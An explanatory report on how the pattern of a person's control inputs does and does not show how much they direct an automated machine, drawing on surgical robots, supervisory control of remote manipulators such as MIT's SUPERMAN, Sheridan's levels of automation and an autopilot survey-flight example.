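# Discrete and continuous control inputs as a measure of human direction of automated systems

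## The distinction and the control terms it relies on

Continuous control means a person guides a machine throughout its work and corrects it as it moves. Discrete control means the person gives separate commands and the machine carries out each one by itself. In surgery, the da Vinci system uses continuous control. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls, and instruments inside the patient follow. Every motion of the robot comes from the surgeon, as Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues note in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022). With discrete control, a surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, then watches a robot sew it and steps in when something goes wrong.

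Several classifications of automated systems rest on the claim that the pattern of a person's inputs shows how much that person directs the machine. They treat a steady stream of small inputs as a sign of close human direction, and a few large inputs as a sign that the machine has taken over part of the job. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots and separated two neighbouring levels by whether the operator has "discrete, rather than continuous, control of the system". Their example is the surgeon who marks the stitches. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), writing about weapons and road vehicles in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, also count the frequency of operator interaction among the factors that make a machine more or less autonomous.

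The claim is plausible, but Yang and colleagues give a reason for caution. On their account, the physician remains in control to a significant extent at every level from 1 to 4, and the robot does essentially what the physician commands. The levels differ in how much detail the physician leaves to the robot. A surgeon who marks the stitches leaves the needle's path to the robot but still chooses where the wound closes. Counting her inputs may not show whether she directs the operation less or directs the same operation in less detail.

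### A tank, a valve and a control loop

The terms come from control engineering, and a water tank can illustrate them. Suppose a village draws water from a tank with a floor area of two square metres, and the water must be 1.5 metres deep. A person at the inlet valve reads the depth on a gauge, compares it with 1.5 metres, opens or closes the valve a little, and reads the gauge again. The gauge is a sensor, a part that measures the state of the thing under control. The valve and whatever turns it are the actuator, the part that acts on that state. The person is the operator.

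A control loop is the repeated cycle of sensing a value, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference. Whoever compares and corrects "closes" the loop. If the village starts to draw ten litres a minute more, the level falls by five millimetres a minute until somebody opens the valve further. While demand is steady, the operator may leave the valve alone for ten minutes. Her control is still continuous in the sense used here, because nothing else would correct the level if it changed.

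An automatic controller can take her place at the valve. An electronic sensor sends it the depth *h*. The controller subtracts this from the desired depth *r* and uses the error, *e* = *r* − *h*, to drive a motor on the valve. In the simplest design the inflow is

*q* = *q*₀ + *K e*,

where *q*₀ is the flow that balances ordinary demand and *K* fixes how strongly the controller reacts. Let *K* be one litre a minute for each millimetre of error. When the village draws its extra ten litres a minute, the level sinks until it stands ten millimetres low. At that depth the valve admits ten litres a minute more than usual, and the sinking stops. (Practical controllers usually add a term that grows for as long as the error lasts, which removes the remaining ten millimetres.)

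The desired depth *r* is the set point, the value that the controller has to reach or hold. The operator now changes it twice a day, entering 2 metres in the evening to build up a reserve for the morning and returning it to 1.5 after breakfast. These two entries replace a day of turning the valve. She no longer determines when or how far the valve opens, but she still determines the depth of the water, and probably gets it more exactly than she did by hand.

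Discrete control, as used below, requires that the machine close the loop between one command and the next. Rare inputs alone do not show that it does. A timer that opens the valve for an hour every morning and evening also needs little attention, but it measures nothing, so the tank runs low on a hot day.

Teleoperation is the operation of a machine from a distance. The operator could work in an office ten kilometres away, with a camera pointed at the gauge and a motor on the valve that she controls from her desk. She can still close the loop herself by watching the picture and nudging the motor, or she can send a new set point twice a day. Both are teleoperation, so describing a system as teleoperated does not specify who is making the corrections.

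### Steering, commanding, monitoring and stopping

People use "controlling a machine" to mean at least four different activities. Steering means making the corrections oneself, as the operator does when she turns the valve. Commanding means giving the machine an instruction that it then carries out, such as a new set point. Monitoring means watching the state of the machine and its work. Stopping means ending what the machine is doing, whether the person then takes over by hand or leaves it idle.

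A single operator may do all of these within an hour. Saeidi and colleagues built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews two ends of bowel together, and tested it on synthetic bowel and four pigs. The operator started the planning, and STAR worked out two sets of stitches, one evenly spaced and one with additional stitches at the corners. The operator then gave a command by choosing between them. STAR placed each stitch and took new images of the tissue. If the tissue had shifted by more than three millimetres, STAR notified the operator, who started a new round of planning. The operator also monitored the work on a screen. When STAR missed a stitch, the operator stopped it, moved the tool a few millimetres through the interface and had it try again, which combines stopping with something close to steering.

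The operator made 20 such corrections over 118 stitches on the synthetic bowel and corrected 29 of 86 stitches in the pigs. In the pigs, Saeidi and colleagues also had the operator adjust the robot's starting position and approve the firing of the needle, for safety and animal care. Part of the rise in human input therefore came from the investigators' caution, and a simple count would not separate that part from the part caused by the robot's greater difficulty with living tissue.

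Monitoring is a worse problem for anyone who wants to infer direction from inputs, because it produces no inputs. An operator who watches the gauge all day leaves the same record as one who has fallen asleep, until the tank is about to overflow. The ability to stop a system raises a similar problem. Firlej and Taeihagh use the ability to override a machine's decision as an example of what they call direct control, but a person can have that ability for years without using it, and her record of inputs would then look the same as that of a person with no stop button.

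Commands also differ in how much the person giving them decides. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the international technical report on medical electrical equipment IEC/TR 60601-4-1 divides the work into generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. A surgeon who marks a line of stitches generates the option herself, whereas STAR's operator selected one of two that the robot had generated. Both seem to give one brief command, but the surgeon who marks the line decides more of what the robot will do. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence under supervision. That command is just as brief and fixes a good deal of the procedure in advance.

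The terms "continuous" and "discrete" therefore apply better to a stretch of work than to a whole machine. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* makes this point about surgery, where autonomy rarely applies to an entire procedure and researchers increasingly assess it task by task.

### Why people want a measure of human direction

Such a measure can be used to settle who is responsible for the result. Since 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has favoured the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" over "surgical robots", on the grounds that all the devices it has cleared need the surgeon's direct and continuous control. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* states that such a device is "not actually a robot". In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and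 colleagues (2024) conclude that the surgeon is therefore entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure.

That reasoning suits the da Vinci well enough but is harder to apply to the TSolution One, a cleared orthopaedic robot that makes a plan for each patient and mills the bone. The surgeon watches but does not guide the cutter by hand. Lee and colleagues report that the more automated devices address this by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot should carry out, so that she remains the final decision-maker. They doubt that this will be enough for robots with more autonomy than today's.

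With weapons, the opposite worry is that a person may supply inputs and still decide very little. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States deliberately avoided the word "control". They quote an American delegation's example of an operator who is involved in every aspect of a weapon but approves the strikes it recommends by "reflexively pressing a button". By the delegation's standard, this operator exercises little or no judgment, even though the input log would contain a human approval for every strike.

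Regulators also have to decide how closely to examine a machine before anyone uses it. Guang-Zhong Yang, first author of the six-level proposal, argued for classification on these grounds, and The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) explained that more complex designs should face more review and testing. Most surgical robots reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Yang and colleagues expected that some future robots might instead need premarket approval, the strictest route. They cite a survey of device companies that put the average cost of reaching the market at about $31 million for 510(k) and $94 million for premarket approval. The average times were 10 months from filing for 510(k) and 54 months from first contact with the agency for premarket approval.

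The FDA has not yet sorted surgical robots this way. Lee and colleagues identified 49 that were cleared between 2015 and 2023, and the agency treats them all as moderate-risk devices. Clinical testing data accompanied 13 of the 42 robots that work under continuous surgeon control, 3 of the 4 that perform preprogrammed tasks, and all 3 that generate a plan for the patient. The last two groups contain only seven devices, too few to establish a rule, and Lee and colleagues add that risk ultimately depends on the procedure. A simple action near an artery may deserve more scrutiny than a complicated one elsewhere.

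The last use is in staffing, to estimate how many machines one person can run. Someone who steers has to be there throughout, which normally means one machine at a time. Someone who commands is, in principle, free between commands, but dividing the length of an operation by the time spent supervising it probably overstates how many machines that person could run. STAR's operations on pigs took 62 minutes on average, of which supervision accounted for 10.2, which gives six robots per operator. If the operator must also attend to the planning, which added 8.5 minutes, it gives about three. Saeidi and colleagues suggested neither figure, and even three is probably too many, because the operator had to be watching to notice a missed stitch, a third of the stitches needed correction, and nobody could schedule those moments so that they never coincided at two operating tables.

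In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described supervision as initiating, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs under automatic control. They warned that although such a system requires less manual work, it still depends on the operator's decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them.

### The two fields where the distinction matters most

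The line between continuous and discrete control has become most explicit in surgical robotics. Saeidi and colleagues use the scale that Yang and colleagues proposed, but note that its categories are broad and lack concrete metrics for distinguishing levels. Dentistry has also adopted the scale. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* places some implant robots at Level 1 because the clinician holds the handpiece throughout and the arm only steadies and constrains it. It places others at Level 2 because the arm drills the bone or inserts the implant according to a plan while the clinician supervises.

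The other field is remotely supported road vehicles. In remote driving, a person drives the car over a video link. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and requests help from a person when it cannot proceed, for example by asking for permission to pass a parked lorry. Legal duties can depend on which of these the person is doing, and American policy has not been uniform about whether a human must be in control at all. Firlej and Taeihagh found that the federal Department of Transportation's framework for automated vehicles no longer assumed a human driver, while some states had written safety drivers into their legislation. The distinction also matters commercially, because remote driving still requires a driver for every moving car, while a company whose staff only answer occasional questions can hope to have each of them support several cars.

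## Supervisory control and the intermittent command

Occasional commands first became attractive as a way to do work on the Moon from Earth. The mechanical arms of the early 1960s worked over short distances, often through direct linkages, so the operator saw each movement as she made it. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and as long to return, so an operator on Earth would see each movement about 2.6 seconds after commanding it. In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) considered what an arm on the Moon would need if its operator were on Earth.

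### Why steady correction fails over a delay

Suppose an operator wants to move a remote hand 100 millimetres to the right, and her picture of the hand is three seconds old. She steers as the person at the water valve did, by reacting to the error she sees. The further the hand seems to be from the target, the faster she moves it:

*v*(*t*) = *K* [100 − *x*(*t* − *T*)],

where *v* is the speed she commands, *x* is the position of the hand, *T* is the delay and *K* fixes how strongly she reacts. Let *K* be 0.6 per second, so that she commands 60 millimetres a second when the picture shows 100 millimetres to go.

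For the first three seconds, the picture shows the hand at rest. The operator keeps commanding 60 millimetres a second, so the real hand travels 180 millimetres, well past the target 100 millimetres from its starting point. Then the picture starts to move. About 1.7 seconds later it shows the hand on the target and she stops, but the real hand is now at about 280 millimetres, 180 too far. The picture goes on to show the hand passing the target, so she pulls it back, again relying on old information, and the next swing is larger.

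Without the delay, the same reactions would bring the hand smoothly to the target. But the delayed hand settles only if *K* times *T* is less than π/2, or about 1.57, and here the product is 1.8. If she reacts half as strongly, the hand overshoots by 40 millimetres and eventually comes to rest. To avoid any overshoot, she would have to reduce *K* to about 0.12 and start at 12 milletres a second. With a longer delay, she would have to react even more weakly.

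A person can control better than this formula because she can remember the commands she has already sent. William Ferrell, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in 1965 that operators working with a delay developed their own strategy of making one movement, then stopping until the picture caught up before making the next. This move-and-wait strategy avoids the growing swings because the operator never corrects the same error twice. Ferrell could also predict how long a task would take from the number of separate movements in it.

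Waiting out the delay after each movement makes a task take longer. If a task needs *N* movements of *m* seconds each and the delay is *T* seconds, it takes roughly *N*(*m* + *T*) seconds. Five two-second movements take 10 seconds without a delay and 25 with a three-second delay. Delicate work needs more small movements and therefore more waiting. Whitney (1968), in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, thought that a significant delay, combined with clumsy equipment and limited feedback, made efficient manipulation almost impossible.

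Move-and-wait also makes an input log easy to misread. The log shows short bursts separated by pauses, as it would if the operator were giving separate commands to a capable machine. But the arm does nothing during the pauses, and only the operator corrects anything. A longer radio link lengthens the pauses, so someone who judged the arm's autonomy by the gaps between inputs would wrongly conclude that it had become more autonomous.

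### Moving the loop to the far end

Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer next to the arm. The operator sends it a goal, such as a position 100 millimetres to the right. The computer reads the hand's position from nearby sensors, compares it with the goal and drives the motors. Its information is a few thousandths of a second old instead of three seconds old, so it can react strongly without overshooting. The operator's signal still takes as long to travel, but the delay is now outside the loop that corrects the hand.

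She then waits out the delay once per command instead of once per movement. If the computer can carry out all five movements in the earlier example from one command, the task takes about 13 seconds instead of 25. She still learns of a mistake three seconds late, and the machine may have been acting on it in the meantime. For this reason, Ferrell and Sheridan wanted a remote unit that could make limited decisions under human supervision.

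Whitney worked out a formal structure for such a computer. It holds a model of the task site, made up of all the consequences of carrying out elementary commands from a limited set. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tried the idea on simulated tasks in which an operator called up automatic programs one after another. His results suggested that supervisory control had some advantages on tasks that were hard to do by direct control.

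### Two definitions and a range

Sheridan later gave "supervisory control" a strict and a looser definition. In the strict sense, one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and actuators. In the looser sense, the computer only needs to translate a person's commands into movements, or sensor readings into a display, and the person may send commands continuously.

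The looser definition includes many machines that most people would call manually controlled. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Superman* (1979), describe an MIT manipulator with several manual modes, and remark that the operator does not have complete control of the arm in any of them. When she pushes a joystick forward, for example, the computer may have to work out which combination of joints will move the hand forward. Under the looser definition this is supervisory control, even though she is steering throughout. Only the strict definition uses the distinction between continuous and discrete control.

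Sheridan placed supervisory control in the middle of a range. At the manual end, a person closes every control loop, with or without a computer's help. Further along, the computer closes some of the loops, then most of them, and the person closes the rest. At the far end, control is fully automatic, and the person can watch the process but not affect it. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) instead puts supervisory control at one extreme and direct control at the other. The two ranges are compatible because *Telerobotics* covers robots under human control, which excludes fully automatic machines.

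The word "supervisor" and the list of a supervisor's duties both came from the workplace. According to Brooks and Sheridan, a human supervisor plans what subordinates should do, teaches them how to do it, monitors them, corrects them when necessary, and trusts them to do as directed. In Sheridan's later version for machines, the supervisor plans by choosing a goal and a way of reaching it, teaches by putting that plan into a form the computer can use, monitors the work, intervenes if it goes wrong or has finished, and learns from the result for next time. Input logs don't record planning or monitoring, so they understate the work of a supervisor who plans for an hour and types for ten seconds.

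### The ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms. It also contains a ten-level scale of automation that later writers have copied and adapted many times. The scale describes how a human and a computer divide a single decision.

| Level | Division of the decision |
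|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
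| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and has to tell the human what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell the human |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human |

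The levels in the table depend on who finds the options, who selects one, who approves it and who is told about it afterwards, not on the size of the job. An operator who picks out a nut, decides to remove it and presses a button marked NUT-OFF is at level 1, because she has made the whole decision and handed over only its execution. If the computer instead proposes each half-turn of the wrist and waits for her approval, she is at level 5, and removing the same nut may take her twenty presses. The second arrangement ranks as more automated even though her inputs are smaller and more frequent.

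The frequency of human input has some connection with the upper half of the scale, because from level 6 upwards the computer needs no approval and so can run without any input.

The wording of the lowest level has also changed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, define level 1 as the computer giving no assistance. The operator with the NUT-OFF button no longer fits that level, because the computer helps her turn the nut, even though it offers her no options. Later schemes handle such cases by rating several functions separately.

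### SUPERMAN removes a nut

SUPERMAN, the MIT manipulator that Brooks and Sheridan describe, shows what an intermittent command contained in practice. Its arm had two halves, which engineers of the time called master and slave. The operator held the master arm, and the remote slave arm copied its movements in six independent directions. The computer, which the laboratory called Murphy, had 64 kilobytes of memory. The operator entered commands on a keypad that had sixteen buttons with two functions each and a dial for setting quantities such as force and distance. The buttons clicked, the console beeped, and a screen repeated each command as the operator entered it.

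The operator wrote a program partly by moving the arm. For NUT-OFF, which unscrews a nut from a bolt, she guided the remote hand onto a nut and pressed a button to record the position. Then she turned the hand half a revolution and recorded that position as well. The finished program had fourteen lines:

| Line | Command | Effect when the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELATIVE | Shifts all recorded positions to fit where the hand is now |
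| 2 | LABEL 1 | Marks the start of a turn |
| 3 | DPATH | Moves the hand to the first recorded position, on the nut |
| 4 | GRASP (200) | Grips the nut with the set force |
| 5 | DPATH | Turns the hand 180 degrees |
| 6 | INCREMENT Y | Pulls the hand 300 counts away from the bolt |
| 7 | IF FORCE Y > 100 | Runs line 8 if the pull meets more force than 100, and otherwise skips it |
| 8 | GOTO 2 | Jumps to line 10, because the nut is still on |
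| 9 | GOTO 3 | Jumps to line 14, because the nut is free |
| 10 | LABEL 2 | Marks the start of the return movement |
| 11 | INCREMENT Y | Moves the hand back by the same 300 counts |
| 12 | OPEN | Lets go of the nut |
| 13 | GOTO 1 | Returns to line 2 for another half-turn |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | Ends the program with the nut in the hand |

A nut still on the bolt resists the pull in line 6, so the test in line 7 sends the program to line 8 and from there to line 10. The hand moves back and lets go, turns back to where it began, grips again and makes another half-turn. This repeats until a pull meets little resistance. The program then skips line 8 and stops, with the hand still holding the nut. In each round, without the operator's help, the computer senses a force, compares it with a threshold and chooses the next step, while the motors hold each joint to its commanded position.

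RELATIVE lets the operator reuse NUT-OFF on any nut. She steers the hand onto the nut, at any angle, and starts the program, which then works from that position. Without RELATIVE, the hand would return to the place where she taught the program and grip whatever was there. She could also join NUT-OFF to a second program that carried the nut to a box in a known place and dropped it in, and store both under one button.

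That single press would therefore stand for her earlier decisions about where to grip and how hard, how far to turn, and when to count the nut as free. Another command, CPATH, recorded the position of the master arm every tenth of a second so that the computer could later reproduce a movement she had steered from beginning to end. On replay, she gives one command and the machine closes the loop, but she has already determined the entire path. Counting only the inputs she gives during execution would miss all the steering she did while recording.

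The program's author also had to know its weak points. SUPERMAN had no touch or proximity sensors on its hand and estimated outside forces from the effort in its joints. If the hand slipped off a tight nut, the pull would meet little resistance and line 7 would treat the nut as free, so someone had to be watching the picture.

### Taking control back

The operator could interrupt a running program in several ways. She could press STOP to halt the arm, then let the program continue, send it to a different label or return to manual control. She could also send the program to another label without stopping it by pressing a numbered button. To take over at once, she could move the master arm, or the joystick or switches if she had been using those. In an emergency, she could press a red panic button to cut power to the arm.

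The computer could also stop on its own. It monitored the force in every joint, and if the arm ran into something, it backed the arm away, sounded a rapid series of beeps and waited for the operator to choose between continuing and taking over.

Letting the operator take back control by pulling on the master arm gave Brooks and Sheridan a problem. While a program ran, the master arm stayed where the operator had left it and the remote arm moved elsewhere. If the remote arm had started copying the master arm's position as soon as she pulled, it would have jumped across the workspace. An aeroplane's autopilot avoids this problem because the pilot's stick sets a rate of change, not a position. Having the master arm follow every programmed movement would have kept the two arms aligned, but some programmed movements were too complicated for a person's hand to follow.

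SUPERMAN therefore preserved the mismatch between the two arms at takeover, then removed it gradually while the operator worked. The rate had to suit her. If the mismatch shrank too fast, it disturbed her movements, and if it shrank too slowly, she had to handle the whole emergency with an arm that did not point where she expected. She could speed up the correction with the STOP button, but could not leave the takeover state until the arms matched. Small mismatches usually disappeared before she noticed them.

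To test a program, she could also run it one line at a time, pressing EXECUTE for each line. This turned one press into dozens without changing what the program did. It gave her a useful chance to stop before each step, but she made no new choice about the nut just by pressing the button more often.

### What the experiment found

In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control on SUPERMAN with four manual modes. In two, the operator moved the master arm and the remote arm copied it. In one of these, the master arm also pushed back, so the operator felt what the remote hand was touching. In the third, the operator set the speed of the hand with a joystick. In the fourth, the operator used on/off switches, one for each direction of movement.

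The six tasks stood for work on the sea floor. Subjects fetched a tool from a rack, put it back, removed a nut, sorted small blocks into two buckets by size, opened or closed a valve, and dug plastic beads with a shovel. They saw the arm only on television, through either one camera or two. For fetching and returning the tool, supervisory control meant pressing a button. In the other four tasks the operator first steered the hand into place and then gave the command, so the time was

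*t* = *t*ᵢ + *t*ₚ,

where *t*ᵢ is the time she spent steering and *t*ₚ is the time the computer took for its part. "Supervisory control" in these results thus includes a stretch of ordinary manual control in most tasks, and that stretch took longer with the more awkward manual modes. Neither term includes the time spent writing the program, which would count heavily against the computer on a job that someone needed done only once.

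There were few subjects. Brooks, the experienced one, had more than 200 hours of practice, four others averaged about 20 hours of training, and two had three hours. Three people took part in each of four tasks, but only one in the valve and digging tasks. The full plan called for 1,120 runs, with five repetitions of each condition. Brooks and Sheridan reduced it to 680, partly by calculating the supervisory times for the nut and the valve. They added the computer's fixed time to the time a subject had needed to reach the part by hand. This is reasonable for a program that runs the same way every time, but the supervisory error counts for those two tasks therefore include only collisions during steering and assume that the computer caused none.

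Overall, supervisory control performed better than every manual mode except the master arm with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to error. The results in the thesis, *Superman*, vary more by task. Both rate modes, the joystick and the switches, were slower than supervisory control on almost every task. The master arm without force feedback was slower only on tasks where feeling the contact helps. Both versions of the master arm beat supervisory control at sorting blocks and digging. On the valve task, supervisory control was faster than every manual mode with one camera view, but with two views it was faster than only the more awkward modes.

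These differences call for some caution. Brooks and Sheridan did not test them for statistical significance in the comparisons of views, and they doubted that the small difference in errors between the force-feedback arm and supervisory control on tool retrieval was reliable. Individual skill also varied widely. After five minutes of practice, one trained subject worked faster than Brooks and made fewer mistakes. The two untrained subjects gained more from supervisory control than the trained ones did, which is plausible because the computer's part of the job took the same time whoever started it.

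Brooks and Sheridan saw no reason in principle why the force-feedback arm should keep its advantage, since a computer could copy the best operator's path and be at least as quick. Their own computer lost time transforming coordinates and calculating paths, and it moved between rigidly defined states, while the subjects blended one movement into the next. They noticed afterward that the subjects had asked for rests between the manual runs because of fatigue and boredom, but had done the supervisory runs back to back. They had not planned to measure this, so it is only weak evidence that a short experiment may undervalue supervision.

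The most important omission was the delay. SUPERMAN could impose a delay of up to six seconds, but Brooks and Sheridan did not get that part of the work ready in time, so their comparison favoured steering. A master arm that let the operator feel contact at once competed well with supervisory control in their laboratory, but would have done much worse on the Moon. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, did include a three-second delay. Their system offered three increasingly automatic levels of supervisory control and a programming language meant for novices. They found an advantage for programmed control with and without the delay.

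Errors were generally rarer under supervisory control, but the block-sorting task produced one that could not occur in the manual modes. The operator steered the hand to each block and then pressed one of two buttons to choose its bucket. She sorted thirteen blocks in quick succession and occasionally pressed the wrong button, so the computer followed her command and carried the block to the wrong bucket. In the manual modes, she chose the bucket over a whole movement of the arm and could change her mind on the way, whereas under supervisory control a single press determined the bucket just as fully.

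## From moving an actuator to setting a mission

Granularity is how large a piece of behaviour one command covers. SUPERMAN's operator could turn a nut by steering the hand, or press one button to have the arm remove it. Other commands fall between these two in granularity, and some cover more than either. Writers divide the range in different ways, but seven steps are enough for most machines: actuator, motion, set point, waypoint, task, goal and mission.

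Chu, Crooks and Freedy (1980), in *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation*, offer a way to think about what changes from one step to the next. They studied underwater arms for the US Navy and treated each job as a hierarchy of tasks. A task has a goal, an object and an action, and the action is itself a sequence of smaller tasks. Raising a sunken engine, for example, includes attaching a cable to it, which includes bringing a hook to a lifting ring, which includes bending the arm at the elbow. The granularity of the operator's command is the level of detail to which she plans the job before passing the plan to the computer, which works out the rest.

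### A survey flight at every step

Suppose a farmer wants photographs of a field 600 metres long and 320 metres wide. A small fixed-wing aircraft takes them from a height of 100 metres, where each picture covers a strip 100 metres across. Neighbouring strips must overlap by 60 per cent so that software can join the pictures, so the aircraft flies eight lines 40 metres apart. At 15 metres a second, each line takes 40 seconds. With ten seconds for each of the seven turns, the survey lasts six and a half minutes.

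The aircraft uses ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. Its documented flight modes for aeroplanes match the first four steps fairly well. A fifth mode and ground-based planning software together cover the task step.

| Step | Mode or tool | What the operator specifies | What the machine corrects by itself | New commands during the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator | MANUAL | Angle of each control surface, motor power | The angle of each surface, nothing else | Almost constant |
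| Motion | FBWA | Bank and pitch angles, motor power | Tilting by gusts | Every few seconds |
| Set point | CRUISE | Direction, height, speed | Drift from those values | 7, one for each turn |
| Waypoint | GUIDED | A point on the map and a height | Departures from the way to that point | 16, one for each end of each line |
| Task | Survey planner and AUTO | Field boundary, height, overlap | Departures from all eight lines | None after the start |
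| Goal | Further software | "Find the dry patches" | Gaps and blurred areas in the pictures | None, unless the goal changes |
| Mission | Further software | "Watch these three fields until harvest" | Pictures that are out of date | None for weeks |

In MANUAL mode, ArduPilot passes the stick movements straight to the control surfaces. The servo motor at each surface still runs a small feedback loop, measuring its own position and driving itself to the commanded one. But if a gust lifts a wing, only the operator can level it again. Some of the earliest remote manipulators worked at this step. Niemeyer describes the electrical arms that Raymond Goertz built for handling radioactive material, whose operators ran the individual motors with an array of on-off switches. These arms were slow and awkward to use, and Goertz later built arms that copied the movements of the operator's hand.

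In FBWA ("fly-by-wire A"), the stick sets an angle, so holding it halfway over produces a moderate bank and letting go levels the wings. The operator still has to make every turn and maintain altitude.

Strictly speaking, a bank angle is also a set point, and the boundary between motion and set point is a matter of degree. The operator would not hold a bank for a minute over this field, but she can leave the height unchanged for the whole flight. CRUISE holds height, speed and direction, but not the aircraft's position relative to the field. If she comes out of a turn ten metres too far to the right, the aircraft flies straight on, ten metres to the right of the line.

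In GUIDED, she clicks on a map, and the aircraft flies to that point and circles there until she chooses another. Some remote-assistance systems for cars also use waypoints. GUIDED takes over more of the flying than CRUISE, but on this field it needs more commands, 16 clicks instead of seven movements of the stick. The number of commands depends on the job as well as the mode. Along a straight pipeline, either mode might need one command in twenty minutes.

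At the task step she draws the boundary of the field and enters the height and the overlap. The planning software calculates the lines, and AUTO flies them and triggers the camera. ArduPilot's documentation calls the stored list of waypoints a "mission", but this report uses the word for something much larger. She could also have placed the same 16 points by hand and uploaded them together. The aircraft would still have received one upload and flown the same route, but she would have set every line herself. One upload can therefore carry 16 waypoint commands or one task command, and a log of transmissions would not show which.

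A goal specifies a result and leaves the method open. To find the dry patches, the software might fly the eight lines, check the pictures, and send the aircraft back at 40 metres to retake a corner that came out blurred. Its loop compares the current map with a complete one. A mission contains several goals that share limited resources. With three fields, one aircraft and a few batteries, the software also has to choose which field to fly today and whether to wait for the wind to drop.

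The names of the steps are not standard. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so NASA's operators do not steer the rovers there. Niemeyer writes that the operator defines the goal of a movement and the rover reaches it using its own sensors. If that goal is a place to drive to, it would be a waypoint on the list above, because it leaves open only how the rover gets there, not what it is there to find out.

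### Loops inside loops

The modes build on one another because each control loop supplies the set point for the loop inside it. Suppose the aircraft is on a survey line and *y* is its distance to the right of that line in metres. A simplified autopilot repeats three calculations many times a second:

*χ*_d = −1.5 *y*

*φ*_d = 1.2 (*χ*_d − *χ*)

*δ* = 0.5 (*φ*_d − *φ*)

Angles are in degrees, and negative values mean left. *χ* is the angle between the aircraft's course and the line, *φ* is its bank angle, and *δ* is the deflection of the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. The small *d* marks a desired value.

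Suppose the aircraft is ten metres to the right of the line, flying parallel to it with its wings level. The first calculation gives a desired course of 15 degrees to the left, the second a desired bank of 18 degrees to the left, and the third nine degrees of aileron. The aircraft starts to roll. As the bank approaches 18 degrees, the ailerons return towards neutral. The banked aircraft turns towards the line, so the difference between the desired and actual course shrinks and the wings come level. As *y* falls, the desired course swings back towards the line, and the aircraft settles on it.

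The first four steps correspond to different quantities in these calculations. In MANUAL, the operator judges everything else by eye and supplies *δ*. In FBWA she supplies *φ*_d, and in CRUISE the course. A waypoint or survey line fixes the place from which the autopilot measures *y*, and the autopilot calculates the rest.

Larger commands can usually be less frequent because they govern quantities that change more slowly. This aircraft can bank in under a second and turn through 15 degrees in two or three, but it takes about ten seconds to return to the line. The inner loops must be faster than the outer ones. If the bank responded as slowly as the position, the flight path could swing from side to side, for much the same reason as the delayed hand on the Moon.

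Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, arrange the control loops of an uncrewed aircraft in three layers. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the navigation loop keeps it on its route and out of forbidden areas, and the outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, here a camera. A further loop monitors the health of the systems. The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since an aircraft must fly stably to follow a route and must follow a route to survey a field. An operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the pictures, so the automation must handle the inner loops first if one person is to manage several aircraft.

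Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, propose putting an autonomy loop around every control loop in a spacecraft. In their terms, control is how a machine does something, and autonomy determines what it does and when. They give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, a machine that could already vacuum and whose autonomy replaces a person's direction about when and where to do it. By that division, a survey aircraft gains control but hardly any autonomy when it holds its own wings level, and gains a good deal of autonomy when it chooses which field to survey that day. Rating the aircraft by how rarely its operator touches the stick would give most of the credit to early steps such as wing levelling, because they reduce the number of inputs fastest.

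A person can join the loops at more than one place, so the system as a whole has no single granularity of control. ArduPilot's stick mixing setting lets the operator nudge the aircraft while an automatic mode is flying it. She can also leave the route to AUTO and aim the camera by hand, which puts her at the task step for the flying and the motion step for the camera. Chu and colleagues designed their command language for this kind of mixture. It combined simple commands with complex ones, and analogic commands, whose movement resembles their meaning, with symbolic ones from a keyboard.

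### Larger commands and performance

Chu and colleagues found that larger commands helped in some cases but not all. They began with a small change, having the operator command the movement of the hand while the computer worked out the joints, which reduced time and errors on most tasks. Automatic movement to stored locations brought no immediate improvement, though it looked promising for some well-specified tasks. Commands the operator had defined in advance saved significant time on a repetitive task, and the saving seemed to grow with practice. Larger commands helped when the job consisted of separate steps with simple paths, or when the operator could not see well. They also thought that awkward communication could make a computer-aided arm worse than a manual one. The best size of command probably depends on how predictable the job is and how hard the command is to express.

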